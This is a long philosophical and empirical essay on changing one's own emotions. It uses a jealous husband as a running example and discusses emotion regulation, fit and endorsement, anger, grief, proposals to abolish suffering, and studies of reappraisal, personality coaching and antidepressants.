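# Changing One's Own Emotions, and Who Should Be Trusted to Do It

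## What does it mean to change one's own emotional responses?

People change how they feel in many ways, and these changes differ greatly in depth. They leave the room, count to ten, talk to a therapist, pour a drink or take an antidepressant. Psychologists study the everyday methods as emotion regulation, doctors prescribe drugs that alter mood for months at a time, and some philosophers and futurists expect that people will eventually be able to redesign the emotions themselves.

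Paul is jealous because his wife, Ruth, has gone to dinner with a colleague. By nine o'clock his chest is tight, he cannot follow the film he is watching, and he wants to look through the messages on her tablet. He knows Ruth has never given him any reason for it. He is ashamed of the evenings he has spoiled and says he wants to stop being jealous.

Paul could mean that he wants tonight's jealousy to end, and a long run might be enough for that. This would change an emotional response, which is what a person feels, notices and has an urge to do on a particular occasion. He could also mean that he wants dinners of this kind to stop making him jealous. This would change an emotional disposition, a standing tendency to respond with a certain emotion to a certain kind of thing. Without this disposition, he would spend Ruth's next dinner watching the film, but he would still be capable of jealousy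 and would probably feel plenty of it if Ruth left him for the colleague. Or he could want never to feel jealousy again, whatever Ruth did. This would change his emotional repertoire, the set of emotions a mind can have.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) points out that some of the things we call emotions are occurrences, such as panic, and others are dispositions, such as hostility. We use "jealous" for both, which makes the difference easy to miss. The depth of a change matters because a mistake can do more harm at a deeper level. If Paul wrongly calms himself tonight, he is less vigilant for one evening. A mistaken change of disposition would affect him for years, in situations he did not have in mind when he made it. Removing jealousy from his repertoire would take away whatever it does for him in every situation.

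### What an emotion does

Philosophers disagree about what an emotion is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sorts their theories into three traditions, which identify emotions with feelings, with evaluations of the world, or with motives. Philosophers agree more about what a typical episode contains. A hiker who meets a grizzly bear appraises it as dangerous, his heart speeds up, he feels dread, his face changes, his attention narrows to the bear, and he has an urge to flee.

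Paul's jealousy has the same parts. He appraises the dinner as a threat to his marriage, where a calmer man would see a meal. Jealousy also directs his attention, so that he notices the colleague's name and stops following the film. This is a nuisance to Paul, but the philosopher Ronald de Sousa has argued that we could hardly think without something like it, because we need a way to ignore most of the endless facts available to us. Jealousy also inclines Paul to pick up the tablet, though it does not force him to. *The Emerging Field of Emotion Regulation*, by the psychologist James Gross (1998), treats emotions as response tendencies for this reason, since a frightened man may whistle instead of running. Finally, jealousy sends a signal. When Ruth comes home and sees Paul's face, she learns that he minds. The economist Robert Frank argues that such signals are convincing because they are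 hard to fake.

A change can affect one of these parts without affecting the others. If Paul keeps his face still when Ruth comes in, he suppresses the signal but doesn't change the appraisal. A beta blocker might slow his racing heart but leave him just as sure that something is going on.

### Fit and endorsement

Apart from asking whether Paul's jealousy is unpleasant, one way to evaluate it is to ask whether it fits. A fitting emotion represents its object correctly. Fear represents its object as dangerous, anger as a slight, and sadness as a loss, so fear of a shark is fitting when the shark is dangerous. Paul's jealousy fits if the colleague really threatens to take Ruth's affection from him, but not if she and the colleague are just discussing a budget.

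Fit differs from having good evidence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls warrant. A swimmer who sees a realistic replica of a shark beside him has warrant for his fear, although the replica is harmless. Suppose Paul finds a record of calls between Ruth and the colleague, who are secretly planning his birthday party. His jealousy is warranted but doesn't fit. If they were having an affair and hid it perfectly, his jealousy would fit, but he would have no good evidence for it. An emotion can also fit without being decent or useful. Amusement at a sexist joke may fit because the joke is funny, yet be morally wrong and unwise to show. Jealousy over a real affair may fit and still drive Ruth away faster.

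People often keep feeling an emotion after they discover that it does not fit. Many people believe that flying is safe and fear it anyway. Paul is in much the same position, which is why reminding him of the facts does so little. Some philosophers hold that for an emotion to fit, the urge it involves must also suit its object, so a mild flirtation might merit unease but not rage. A small minority deny that emotions represent anything, so they need another explanation for why we ask whether a frightened person was really in danger.

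A person endorses an emotion or desire they have when they approve of it on reflection. Endorsement therefore concerns an emotion's relation to the person who has it, while fit concerns its relation to the world. The idea of endorsement owes a great deal to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). In Frankfurt's terms, a first-order desire is a desire to do or not to do something, such as Paul's desire to read Ruth's messages. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain desire. Frankfurt imagines a physician who treats addicts and wants to feel their craving in order to understand them, but has no wish to take the drug. Usually people want more than to have a particular desire. They also want it to be the one that moves them to act, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. Paul, for example, wants his desire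 to leave the tablet alone to be the one he acts on.

Frankfurt makes the point with two drug addicts who have the same physiological condition and always give in to their cravings. One hates his addiction, struggles against it, and has sided with his desire to abstain, so he can meaningfully say that the craving moves him against his will. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, does not care which of his desires wins. A jealous wanton would search the tablet or leave it alone, whichever impulse was stronger. He would never ask whether he wanted to be a man who searches tablets, so he could not want, in the way Paul does, to stop being jealous.

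Frankfurt's test is weak, as he concedes. A person may form second-order volitions without serious thought about what is at stake, and second-order desires may conflict with each other. Paul may want to be rid of his jealousy and also treasure it as proof that he loves Ruth. This is why endorsement requires reflection, and why Frankfurt did not stop at the second order. Rereading Frankfurt's articles, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon noticed that over twenty-five years they came to focus on which higher-order elements a person identifies with wholeheartedly.

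Frankfurt's account is also hard to apply to jealousy because he wrote about desires, and jealousy includes an appraisal and a feeling as well. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) grants that it makes sense to call an emotion a person's own, but finds it unclear how his account would generalize. The simplest extension is to ask whether Paul, on reflection, approves of feeling this way about this kind of thing. This test is rough, but it distinguishes whether a person endorses an emotion from whether the emotion fits the situation. A husband who believes that any real man is jealous endorses a jealousy that may not fit, while a wife whose husband is deceiving her may feel a fitting jealousy that she doesn't want.

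### Five points at which to influence an emotion

Most of what people do about their emotions targets the response. Gross defines emotion regulation as whatever people do, knowingly or not, to affect which emotions arise in them, when, and how those emotions feel and show. This includes strengthening emotions, as bill collectors do when they work themselves into anger. Researchers had already counted more than 200 strategies for changing a mood, and Gross proposed ordering the strategies by when each has its main effect. The resulting process model has five such points in time. A review of digital help for adolescents, *Self-directed digital interventions for the improvement of emotion regulation*, calls it "by far the most influential" account of the subject.

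Situation selection means approaching or avoiding people, places or things because of how they will make one feel. Paul could see a friend on the evenings when Ruth is out, or stay away from her office parties. The later harm may outweigh the relief. A shy person who avoids company, for example, feels less anxious but may end up isolated. Choosing well takes self-knowledge, and Gross thinks people may need help choosing from parents, partners or therapists.

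Situation modification means changing part of the occasion while still letting it happen. Paul asks Ruth to ring him at ten, or joins the two of them for coffee. Much of the burden then falls on Ruth, who has to rearrange her evening around her husband's feelings.

With attentional deployment, the dinner goes ahead as planned and Paul does a crossword to distract himself. Attention can also make matters worse. According to research that Gross cites, rumination prolongs and deepens depression. Paul is ruminating when he replays the way Ruth said the colleague's name.

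In cognitive change, he changes what the situation means to him. He might tell himself that Ruth goes to these dinners because she enjoys her job. Gross calls this reappraisal. It can even replace one emotion with another, as when anger at a bully turns into pity.

Response modulation comes last, when the emotion is already under way. Paul breathes slowly, drinks a whisky, or greets Ruth with a forced smile.

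If the model is right, early and late strategies should have different consequences. *Emotion regulation* (Gross, 2002) describes an experiment that tested this. Participants watched a short film of an arm amputation. One group reappraised the film, trying to think about it in a way that left them feeling nothing. Another hid their reactions, and a third just watched. Both reappraising and hiding reduced the visible signs of disgust. Only reappraisal reduced reported disgust, while hiding increased the activity of the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for exertion. People told to feel nothing may report what the experimenter wants to hear, but a later study that measured the startle reflex also found a weaker emotional response after reappraisal. If jealousy works like disgust, Paul's smile may deceive Ruth but leave him as jealous as before and put his body under some strain.

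Gross acknowledges that his model does not explain the mechanisms involved and that it treats the process as linear, though it is often circular. For example, Paul sulks, Ruth becomes defensive, and her defensiveness becomes the next situation. *Emotion regulation theory of James Gross*, from How Emotions Are Made, adds that the model originally assumed that emotions are reactions to the world. Theorists who think the mind constructs emotions from more general processes would question this assumption. Techniques that allow a surgeon to operate may also help a torturer ignore distress, and the model does not address whether regulating an emotion is good.

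Paul could use all five strategies on Tuesday and be just as jealous on Friday. Repetition might change that. Gross places regulation on a continuum from effortful to automatic, and if a kinder interpretation of Ruth's dinners began to occur to Paul automatically, this would differ little from a change in his disposition.

### Drugs, stimulation and redesign

Gross classes drugs as response modulation, along with exercise and alcohol. That fits a beta blocker taken for one evening, but it fits an antidepressant less well, since a patient who takes one every day for months hopes to become less prone to low or anxious responses. May (2026) outlines the chemistry in *Should We Manipulate Emotions?*, a lecture at Gresham College in London. Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors, the group of antidepressants that includes Prozac, slow the removal of serotonin, one of the brain's chemical messengers.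 Psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, mimics serotonin and can produce euphoria and hallucinations. Electrical and magnetic stimulation alter the activity of brain circuits more directly, with a current or a magnetic field.

None of these is precise enough to change Paul's jealousy about dinners and nothing else. One worrying example of such precision occurs in nature. As May describes, the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii* replaces infected rodents' inborn fear of cats with an attraction to cat urine. The rodent is then more likely to be eaten, which gets the parasite into the cat, where it reproduces. This drastic change of disposition serves the parasite at the rodent's expense.

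Changing the repertoire of emotions a person can have would go further still, for example by deleting jealousy or adding an emotion no human has ever had. Such changes remain hypothetical, but they have been central to the argument about how far people should go in changing their emotions.

That argument has a long history. The Greek and Roman Stoics regarded emotions as false judgments that people could cure by learning to judge correctly. In the 1990s the dispute was about Prozac. The psychiatrist Peter Kramer had coined the term "cosmetic psychopharmacology" in 1990 for using drugs to move people from one normal state to another that they prefer, and in *Listening to Prozac* (1993) he described patients who seemed "better than well". Critics saw this as naive consumerism, while the philosopher Arthur Caplan held that the choice belongs to the individual, not to governments or doctors.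 In the 2000s, futurists considered minds that could rewrite their own emotions in ways no existing drug could. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, argued in 2009 that people should wait until they are wiser before making such changes.

### Whether to change, and who decides

Kramer's patients raise the question of whether a change is good, while Caplan's claim is about who should decide. These questions are easy to confuse when Paul goes for a run, because he makes the decision, carries it out and lives with the result. For an antidepressant, he needs a doctor to prescribe it and a regulator to have approved it. For a new emotional repertoire, he would need someone who could rework a mind. Paul may be right that his jealousy should go and still be a poor judge of how to remove it, and a doctor who could remove it expertly might have no right to decide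 that it should go.

In his 1998 article, Gross limited emotion regulation to a person's own emotions. He had once used the term more widely, but gave that up because influencing other people's emotions may involve quite different motives and goals. The definition had widened again by 2020, when McRae and Gross, in *Emotion Regulation*, included attempts to influence emotions "in ourselves or others". The deeper means of changing emotion make the older distinction between oneself and others worth keeping. May ends his lecture by asking how far we should go in pulling the molecular levers of emotion, and "we" could be the person who has the emotion, a doctor, the state, or a mind far more capable than any of them.

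## What reasons are there to change an emotion or to leave it alone?

Paul complains that his jealousy doesn't fit his situation and that it spoils his evenings. Each complaint gives him a reason to change it, but he could have one without the other. Jealousy over a real affair would fit and could still do harm. If a man with no cause for jealousy brought his wife flowers because of it, his jealousy would be unfitting but fairly harmless.

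It is easy to confuse whether an emotion is wrong to feel with whether it is accurate. In 2000 the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson gave the name "moralistic fallacy" to a common version of this mistake, which is concluding that an emotion misrepresents the situation because it is wrong to feel it. Suppose a novelist envies a rival who has won a prize. His envy represents the rival as having something good that he lacks, and the rival does have it. A friend tells him that envy is ugly and that he shouldn't feel it. The friend may be right, but that doesn't show that the prize is worthless or that he has one too. The philosopher Yao replies that many familiar moral criticisms of emotions don't depend on this inference. The friend can call his envy ungenerous, for instance, without saying anything about its accuracy.

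An emotion can also fit a situation without being useful in it. In *The Rationality of Emotions Across Time*, Moller (2025) gives the example of a soldier going into mortal combat. Panic may well fit his situation, yet it would be rational for him to take a pill that blocks it, because he would fight better.

A person who gets rid of an unfitting emotion loses no accuracy, but someone whose emotion is fitting and harmful has to give up some accuracy to get relief. Whether this is a real loss depends on whether it matters that our feelings fit, apart from anything they lead us to do.

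Kahane (2011), in *Reasons to Feel, Reasons to Take Pills*, distinguishes hedonic reasons, which are reasons to feel as good as possible, from affective reasons, which are reasons to feel what a situation calls for. Physical pain and pleasure involve only hedonic reasons. Nobody can sensibly criticise a man for failing to enjoy his lunch, and a man with a headache has good reason to take an aspirin. Grief hurts too, but a death gives the bereaved a reason to feel it. Kahane thinks most of us put this reason ahead of feeling good, since few people would approve of taking a nice holiday that prevented them from grieving for someone they loved.

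Some people reply that feelings matter only because they affect how we behave. Kahane responds with the example of a woman who is about to die. She may have reason to feel regret or satisfaction about her life, or affection for some people and disappointment in others, even if these feelings can't affect what she does. A sceptic could say that only the pleasantness of her last hours matters, but he would then have to recommend satisfaction even if she had wasted her life, which many people would hesitate to do.

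Kahane applies the distinction to a man who has lost his job and becomes steadily more desperate. If his unhappiness is out of proportion to his loss, he has strong reasons to relieve it, even without a diagnosis of depression. If it is broadly the right response to his circumstances, it seems wrong for him to take a pill that greatly reduces it. Kahane allows that this priority of appropriate feeling over relief may have a limit. We sometimes keep very bad news from a person who is already miserable, although the news would give him a good reason to feel worse.

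### Anger that does no good

In *On Anger*, the Roman philosopher Seneca argues for getting rid of anger entirely. He says that being angry (an emotional response) differs from being irascible (an emotional disposition) as a drunken man differs from a drunkard. His opponents, who follow Aristotle, would keep a moderate amount of anger because it gives people courage. Seneca replies that "a moderate passion is nothing but a moderate evil". He thinks it is easier to keep a dangerous passion out than to control it once it is in, because anger changes the mind that would have to hold it back. He also argues that if anger obeys reason, it is no longer anger, and if it doesn't, it is as useless as a soldier who ignores the signal to retreat.

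He also thinks we can do without anger. A hunter kills animals without being angry with them, and gladiators who lose their tempers expose themselves to wounds. A good ruler punishes as a doctor treats a patient, starting with mild remedies and using painful ones only if those fail.

Part of Seneca's case is true by definition, since he calls a passion anger only when it is out of control. People can learn to govern anger in the ordinary sense of the word. *The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan and Law, 2026), an interview, discusses non-violent political movements that teach their members to stay outwardly calm while feeling angry, even when someone is assaulting them. The philosopher Amia Srinivasan says this takes a lot of training and is much easier in a group.

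Srinivasan's (2018) main reply to critics of anger does not depend on whether people can control it. *The Aptness of Anger* begins with a 1965 Cambridge Union debate between the writer James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley. Buckley conceded that white Americans discriminated against Black Americans, but warned that Black anger would meet with white violence. Srinivasan accepts, for the sake of argument, that anger generally makes things worse, but asks whether it may still be apt, or fitting. Anger is apt only if someone has really committed a moral violation and the angry person knows about it, is angry because of it, and is angry in proportion to it. Lifelong fury at a friend who lied about liking your cooking would be out of proportion.

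In private life, we already separate the question of whether anger is justified from the question of whether it helps. If an unfaithful lover tells you not to get angry because it will only make him cheat more, his prediction may be correct. But Srinivasan says he has now wronged you twice, first by cheating and then by refusing to consider whether your anger is justified.

Seneca could object that anger is never apt because it always includes a desire to punish, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum makes a similar objection today. Srinivasan doubts that anger must include a desire for revenge. A woman betrayed by a friend may want the friend to recognise the pain she caused, without wanting to hurt her in return.

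Srinivasan thinks we would lose something if we felt calm about injustice, even if we still recognised it and acted against it. She imagines a person who holds all the correct moral beliefs and does everything she ought to do, but feels nothing about the wrongs she knows of. In Srinivasan's view, this person has done nothing wrong but lacks something, as would someone who knew that a painting was beautiful but could not appreciate it. Seneca would probably admire the person she imagines. The comparison with beauty will persuade only people who already believe that appreciating a thing is worth more than knowing about it. Srinivasan answers that the same scepticism would undermine anything else we value for its own sake, including truth and knowledge.

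She accepts that a person sometimes does more good by giving up apt anger, but says this is still a sacrifice. She considers a victim of racism whose blood pressure would rise dangerously if he got angry. Having to choose between his health and a justified emotion is an injustice in addition to the racism, and she calls it affective injustice. A critic of anger therefore has to explain why harm should always outweigh aptness.

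Srinivasan notes that much of this argument also applies to eradicating the capacity for anger. But the sacrifice seems larger in that case. The man with high blood pressure has a good reason to stay calm today, but if he got rid of his capacity for anger, he would also be unable to feel it when it was apt and safe.

Aptness may be a reason to keep one's anger, but not all anger is apt. Bertram (2019), in *Haters gonna hate*, finds Srinivasan persuasive but points out that we need an independent theory of morality to judge when anger is apt. In her later interview, Srinivasan stresses that people can be angry about losing something they had no right to, or can blame the wrong people for a real hardship. A person's certainty that they have been wronged is therefore poor evidence that they should stay angry.

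### Why grief fades

Grief is a harder test, because it usually fades while the loss remains. Moller reads the research as showing that most people recover from a bereavement within months, yet a widow may miss her husband no less by then. If her grief was in proportion to her loss at first, her later calm seems out of proportion to it.

Moller's explanation is that emotions have to reset to work. He imagines a son who becomes furious with his parents at ten and stays at maximum fury for ever. The son could not tell from his anger when they wronged him again, or how badly, just as an alarm that never stops ringing cannot warn of a second burglar. Similarly, a mother whose grief never lessened could not register later misfortunes properly. Moller suggests that happiness and sadness resemble a derivative in mathematics, which measures how fast something is changing, because they respond more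 to whether life is getting better or worse than to how good or bad it is overall.

The need to reset explains why grief fades, but Moller denies that it makes fading a fitting response to the loss. He compares fading grief with our response to large numbers. Because our emotions have a limited range, we don't feel a thousand times worse about 10,000 deaths than about ten, and nobody concludes from this that each further death matters less.

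The philosophers Oded Na'aman and Berislav Marušić disagree. They think that whether an emotion is fitting depends partly on what a person has already felt, so once the widow has grieved for her husband, it may be fitting for her to grieve less. Moller objects with the case of a new father whose joy has worn off after a few weeks. Months later a journal rejects his article, and he feels crushed until he looks at his baby and is intensely happy again. If the earlier joy had used up his reasons for joy, this second joy would be unfitting, which seems absurd. Moller also asks why three months of grief should be right when two hours or ten years would not be. He suspects that people pick three months because that is roughly how long grief lasts.

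Moller's own view has the awkward consequence that, as far as fit is concerned, the widow ought to be almost as distraught in June as in January. He accepts this, but adds that fit is only one consideration. She also has practical reasons to recover, and on his view she can see a therapist even if her grief fits.

The dispute affects what we should think of a drug for grief. In an answer on the website AskPhilosophers, the philosopher Greenberg (2010) discusses a thought experiment by the critic Louis Menand, who imagines a pill that removes the sleeplessness, weeping and loss of appetite of bereavement but leaves your love for the dead person and your memories intact. If you would feel better in six months anyway, would you take it today? On Moller's view, your calm would still be unfitting in six months, and the pill only makes it come sooner. Na'aman could object that you would reach this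 calm without the grieving that makes it fitting. Kahane's holiday example suggests a different objection, which is that for six months you would fail to feel what you had most reason to feel.

Kahane nevertheless uses the same research to defend drugs that improve mood. He defines a mood as a general emotional orientation that shapes a person's more specific emotions. Each of us seems to have a partly inherited level of happiness that we tend to return to after good and bad events, so one man may be gloomier than another because of his genes, although his life is no worse. Kahane argues that if our feelings already respond so poorly to our reasons, there was never a natural emotional life for a drug to corrupt, and a drug could improve the gloomy man's responses. This does not show that a particular drug would do so, since one that raised his mood might also make him less responsive to real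 losses.

### Happiness in degrees

The British philosopher David Pearce wants to go much further. In *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?*, Pearce (2017) proposes using biotechnology, above all genetic engineering, to abolish suffering in every creature that can feel. He argues that social reform cannot do this because people drift back towards their inherited level of happiness however much their circumstances improve. He cites studies in which people paralysed in accidents were typically as happy six months later as before. Kahane is more cautious about such findings and notes that people do not always fully recover from severe disability and do not get used to physical pain or constant noise.

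Pearce's moral argument starts from agony. A person who has just caught her hand in a door has no patience with reminders of the finer things in life, because intense pain takes priority over them. Psychological pain can be as bad, and Pearce blames it for most of the world's more than 800,000 suicides each year. He argues that other people's suffering is, from an impartial point of view, as urgent as one's own. This is a powerful reason to prevent agony but a much weaker reason to abolish mild disappointment, which does not take priority over everything else.

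One objection to eliminating pain is that pain is useful, because it makes us take our hand off a hot stove. Pearce agrees that we could not safely replace it with constant bliss. For now, he rejects wireheading, in which electrodes directly stimulate the brain's pleasure centres, partly because people in uniform bliss would stop responding to the world around them. He instead proposes gradients of well-being, in which people would still feel better at some times than at others, but even their worst moments would be pleasant.

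An example with invented numbers shows how this is supposed to keep the signal. Suppose a good dinner feels like +2 and a toothache like −7. If we add 10 to every experience, the dinner feels like 12 and the toothache like 3. The toothache is still nine points worse, so a person who responds to the difference has the same incentive to ring the dentist, but she never feels bad. Pearce argues that responding intelligently depends on sensitivity to such differences, whatever the absolute level. He therefore hopes to keep "functional analogues" of pain, anxiety and guilt, which would serve the same purposes without feeling unpleasant. People could also keep their tastes, so that someone who prefers Mozart to Beethoven would still do so while enjoying both far more. Pearce himself would change more than this, and suggests that something like jealousy might disappear entirely.

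Moller's point about resetting does not defeat the scheme, since Pearce would keep the tendency to return to a normal level and only raise that level. Moller's point about limited range is a bigger problem. If the best possible feeling stayed at 10, we could not add 10 to every experience. We would have to fit them all between 0 and 10, which would shrink the differences between them. Pearce expects biotechnology to raise the maximum too, but nobody has yet built such a mind.

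He does have some evidence from people who are hyperthymic, meaning that their mood is naturally and persistently very high. He says they are energetic and productive, and respond appropriately to what happens around them. At the other extreme, some people with lifelong depression seem to be motivated entirely by degrees of feeling bad. If that is possible, perhaps a person could also be motivated entirely by degrees of feeling good.

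The Canadian ethicist Mark Walker bases a more modest proposal on the same cheerful people. Walker, who coined the term "bio-happiness" for happiness raised by biological means, argues that drugs could give the rest of us the cheerfulness these people get from their genes. He points out that happier people tend to be healthier and achieve more, and that many moral theories, not only utilitarianism, value happiness. These associations do not show that the mood causes the success, because health and achievement also make people happy. Still, such people show that a person can be far happier than average and live competently. They are weaker evidence for Pearce's proposal, since very cheerful people still feel pain.

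### What the happier person might lose

P. F. Strawson argued in his lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that some unpleasant emotions are part of treating other people as persons. If a man treads on your hand by accident, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent only the contempt. Strawson called resentment, gratitude, forgiveness and hurt feelings reactive attitudes, because they are reactions to the good or ill will that others show us. He contrasted them with an objective attitude, in which we see a person as someone to manage, treat or train. We take this attitude towards someone who is severely deranged, and occasionally towards a difficult colleague when we are tired of quarrelling with him. Someone who always took it towards everyone could not have friendships or adult love as we know them.

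Seneca's ruler, who punishes as a doctor treats the sick, takes an objective attitude to his subjects. Paul would risk taking the same attitude to Ruth if he removed every painful emotion she could cause him. If she had an affair, he might see a problem in the marriage and deal with it sensibly, and she might reasonably wonder whether she mattered to him.

Pearce could answer that Paul would still feel worse about an affair than about a faithful wife, and that Ruth would learn to recognize the difference if everyone's feelings worked in the same way. He also wants to increase people's capacity for empathy and trust. Strawson thought we could not give up the reactive attitudes altogether, but said that if we had the choice, it would be rational to weigh what human life would gain and lose. Pearce's technology would give us this choice. Strawson's argument implies that losing resentment and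 gratitude would be a serious loss, but it doesn't settle whether ending suffering would be worth that loss.

President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics worried that our feelings would stop depending on what happens in our lives. In *Beyond Therapy* (2003), it argued that we want to be satisfied because of what we have done and whom we have loved, and warned that drugs might keep us "bright" in the face of things that ought to sadden or outrage us. Kahane quotes these passages and reads them as a worry about affective reasons, separate from whether a drugged person's happiness is really his own. He takes the worry seriously even when a person has plenty to be happy about. If a man's life is going well but he is happy only because he took a pill, he feels what he ought to feel, but the pill is the reason he feels it, not how well his life is going.

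Gradients of well-being answer part of this worry. A person whose feelings rise at good news and fall at bad news is still responding to her life, even if bad news no longer makes her feel bad. Pearce predicts that our descendants' worst moments will be better than today's peak experiences, so a widower at his wife's funeral would feel better than most people now feel at their weddings. He would still feel worse than on the day before she died, and that drop might be enough for him to register the loss. Kahane would not be satisfied, because he holds that we should feel bad about bad things. Pearce can keep much of what grief does for us, but he has to accept that the widower's feelings would not fit his loss. He thinks ending suffering matters more.

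Kahane's position lies between Pearce's and the Council's. Although he puts affective reasons before hedonic ones, he believes that we have stronger reason to feel good about good things than to feel bad about bad things, and that we should on the whole look on the bright side. He therefore sees a reason to favour drugs that raise mood, especially for people who find it hard to enjoy what is good in their lives. He does not think this justifies permanent cheerfulness, which he says we dislike even in a saint if the people he loves are dying. Since we sometimes have good reason to feel bad, he also sees a use for treatments that would help people grieve. His case for the existing drugs depends partly on whether they help people appreciate good things or merely make them feel better, which he regards as a question for experiment.

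## What happens when people try to change their emotions now?

Researchers have run experiments on mood drugs like those Kahane discusses and on training. If Paul read the results before doing anything about his jealousy, he would want to know whether people got the change they wanted and whether anything else about them changed.

### Reappraising a pandemic

*A multi-country test of brief reappraisal interventions on emotions* (Wang, Goldenberg et al., 2021) tested reappraisal on 21,644 people in 87 countries and regions in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups, then showed them ten news photographs about the pandemic and asked them to rate how bad and how good each one made them feel. One group learned to reinterpret what they saw, for example by remembering that lockdown was temporary because scientists were working on a vaccine.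 Another learned to look for something good in it, such as having more time to paint. The third group reflected on their feelings, and the fourth responded as they naturally would.

Both kinds of reappraisal helped about equally. On a five-point scale, the people who reappraised rated their negative feelings about the photographs at about 2.7 on average, compared with about 3.2 for everyone else. Psychologists often express a difference like this as Cohen's *d*, which divides it by how much people's scores vary. Here *d* was 0.39, so the average person who reappraised felt less bad than roughly 65 per cent of the people who didn't. The effect was larger for positive feelings about the photographs (0.59) and smaller for negative feelings about the pandemic as a whole (0.24).

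People who felt less afraid might have become careless, so Wang and colleagues asked participants whether they planned to stay at home and wash their hands over the following week. They found no significant difference between those who had reappraised and those who had not, although they measured plans rather than behaviour. Their instructions had also reminded participants that fear and sadness are sometimes helpful, rather than encouraging them to stop worrying altogether.

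In other settings, reappraisal has changed people's political views as well as their emotions. Wang and colleagues cite a brief training during the Israeli–Palestinian conflict that reduced anger at the other side and increased support for conciliatory policies, and a replication during the conflict in Colombia. Someone who signed up only to learn to manage their feelings could therefore come away with different politics. Many of us would welcome the shift toward conciliation, but Srinivasan would want to know whether the anger was apt.

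Participants in the pandemic trial rated their feelings just after learning a technique for improving them, and some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The group that reflected on their feelings was included partly to address this problem, but the trial did not measure whether its members expected as much benefit as the others. The researchers also note that reappraisal improved people's current mood by at least as much as being in full lockdown worsened it. This comparison favors reappraisal, since a lockdown lasted for weeks and nobody checked whether participants still felt better the next morning. Paul has good reason to try reinterpreting Ruth's dinner tonight, but the trial gives him no reason to think that her next dinner will bother him less.

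### Choosing a new trait

To change how he feels about future dinners, Paul would have to change a disposition. Most research on lasting change is about personality traits, which are broader. Negative emotionality, also called neuroticism, is a tendency to feel anxious, sad or irritable in many kinds of situation, so reducing it would change many emotional dispositions.

Olaru, Stieger and colleagues (2022), in *Personality change through a digital-coaching intervention*, examined data from a trial in which 1,523 people each chose a trait to increase or reduce. A smartphone app coached them for three months through daily chatbot conversations. People using the app reported more change than people on a waiting list, and the change was still there three months after the coaching ended. Among people who wanted more of a trait, the reported increase was moderate (*d* = 0.52). However, people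 on the waiting list got the app after only a month, so we don't know how they would have changed over the full six months without it.

Friends, relatives and partners also rated the participants. They noticed an increase in people who wanted more of a trait (*d* = 0.35), though a smaller one than those people reported themselves. They noticed no significant change in people who wanted less of a trait. This is discouraging for Paul, because reducing negative emotionality was the most common goal. Perhaps friends can more easily see that someone is going to more parties than that he is less anxious. The participants may also have changed how they described themselves more than how they felt. Olaru and colleagues similarly note that the self-reflection involved in coaching may affect how people interpret the questions.

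Only 552 of the 1,523 participants completed the questionnaire at the end of the coaching, and people who saw no improvement may have been more likely to give up. Olaru and colleagues found that many of these 552 had changed only part of the trait they chose. Those who wanted to be more extraverted said they had become much more sociable, but reported no such increase in the other components of extraversion. Those who wanted to be more conscientious said they were more organised and productive, but the rest of the trait hardly changed. In this smaller sample, the observers reported only small changes that could have been due to chance.

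*Personality intervention affects emotional stability and extraversion similarly*, by one of the researchers, describes a more recent trial that trained people in person for eight weeks. The 165 participants, who were either young adults or in their sixties and seventies, wanted to handle stress and difficult people better. Both age groups reported becoming more emotionally stable and more extraverted, and by almost the same amount. On an indirect test, which infers how people see themselves without asking them, they became more extraverted but not more emotionally stable. The researcher says that another recent study did find a change in emotional stability on indirect measures, so the reason for the discrepancy is unclear. The researcher also claims to have been changed by working on the project, but adds that colleagues would have to confirm it.

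The largest body of evidence comes from people who were trying to get better and whose personalities changed as a side effect, presumably a welcome one. Olaru and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 207 studies of clinical treatment, mostly for mental health problems, in which patients' personalities changed markedly over an average of 24 weeks. Neuroticism fell the most. The changes levelled off after eight to ten weeks but lasted beyond the end of treatment.

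### Is it the drug or the recovery?

Depressed people often describe themselves as more anxious and withdrawn than they do when they are well, so any treatment that lifts their depression may seem to change their personality. But according to *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits*, one placebo-controlled trial in depressed patients suggested that paroxetine, an SSRI antidepressant, affects neuroticism and extraversion separately from its effect on depression.

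An analysis in *Specific Pharmacological Effects of Paroxetine Comprise Psychological but Not Somatic Symptoms* supports this. Neuroticism fell more in patients on paroxetine than in those on placebo, even after the researchers adjusted for psychological symptoms such as low mood and anxiety. But the adjustment relies on symptom questionnaires, and any part of a patient's recovery that they miss can look like a change in personality.

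A drug that acts directly on personality should also affect people who aren't depressed. *Effect of Chronic Escitalopram versus Placebo on Personality Traits* tested this by giving escitalopram, a different SSRI, to healthy close relatives of people with depression. It found no major effect on neuroticism. But none of these relatives was very neurotic at the start, so there may not have been much to reduce. A drug might bring an anxious person closer to the average but do little for someone who is already there.

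Patients' personalities have also changed after psilocybin therapy. In *Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment*, depressed patients in both groups became less neurotic, less disagreeable and less impulsive over six weeks. They also became more open to experience, a change few people seek treatment for. The patients who had psilocybin therapy became less introverted as well. Because these figures compare patients with themselves before treatment, we can't tell how much of the change came from either drug and how much came from recovering or expecting to improve.

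### Feeling less of everything

Patients who take SSRIs often complain that the drug dulls their good feelings along with the bad, an effect called blunting. *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity* (Langley, Armand and colleagues, 2023) tested what one SSRI, escitalopram, does in people without depression. For about 26 days, 32 healthy volunteers took escitalopram and 34 took a placebo. Neither the volunteers nor the researchers knew who was getting which.

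The volunteers then did a series of tests, two of which required them to learn from rewards. People tend to repeat a choice that has just been rewarded. In one of these tests, the escitalopram group did so less than the placebo group. In the other, the groups made similar numbers of errors, but a computer model of their individual choices suggested that rewards and penalties influenced the escitalopram group less. The researchers call this lower reinforcement sensitivity and think it may partly explain the blunting that patients describe. Escitalopram did not affect memory, attention or the other abilities they tested.

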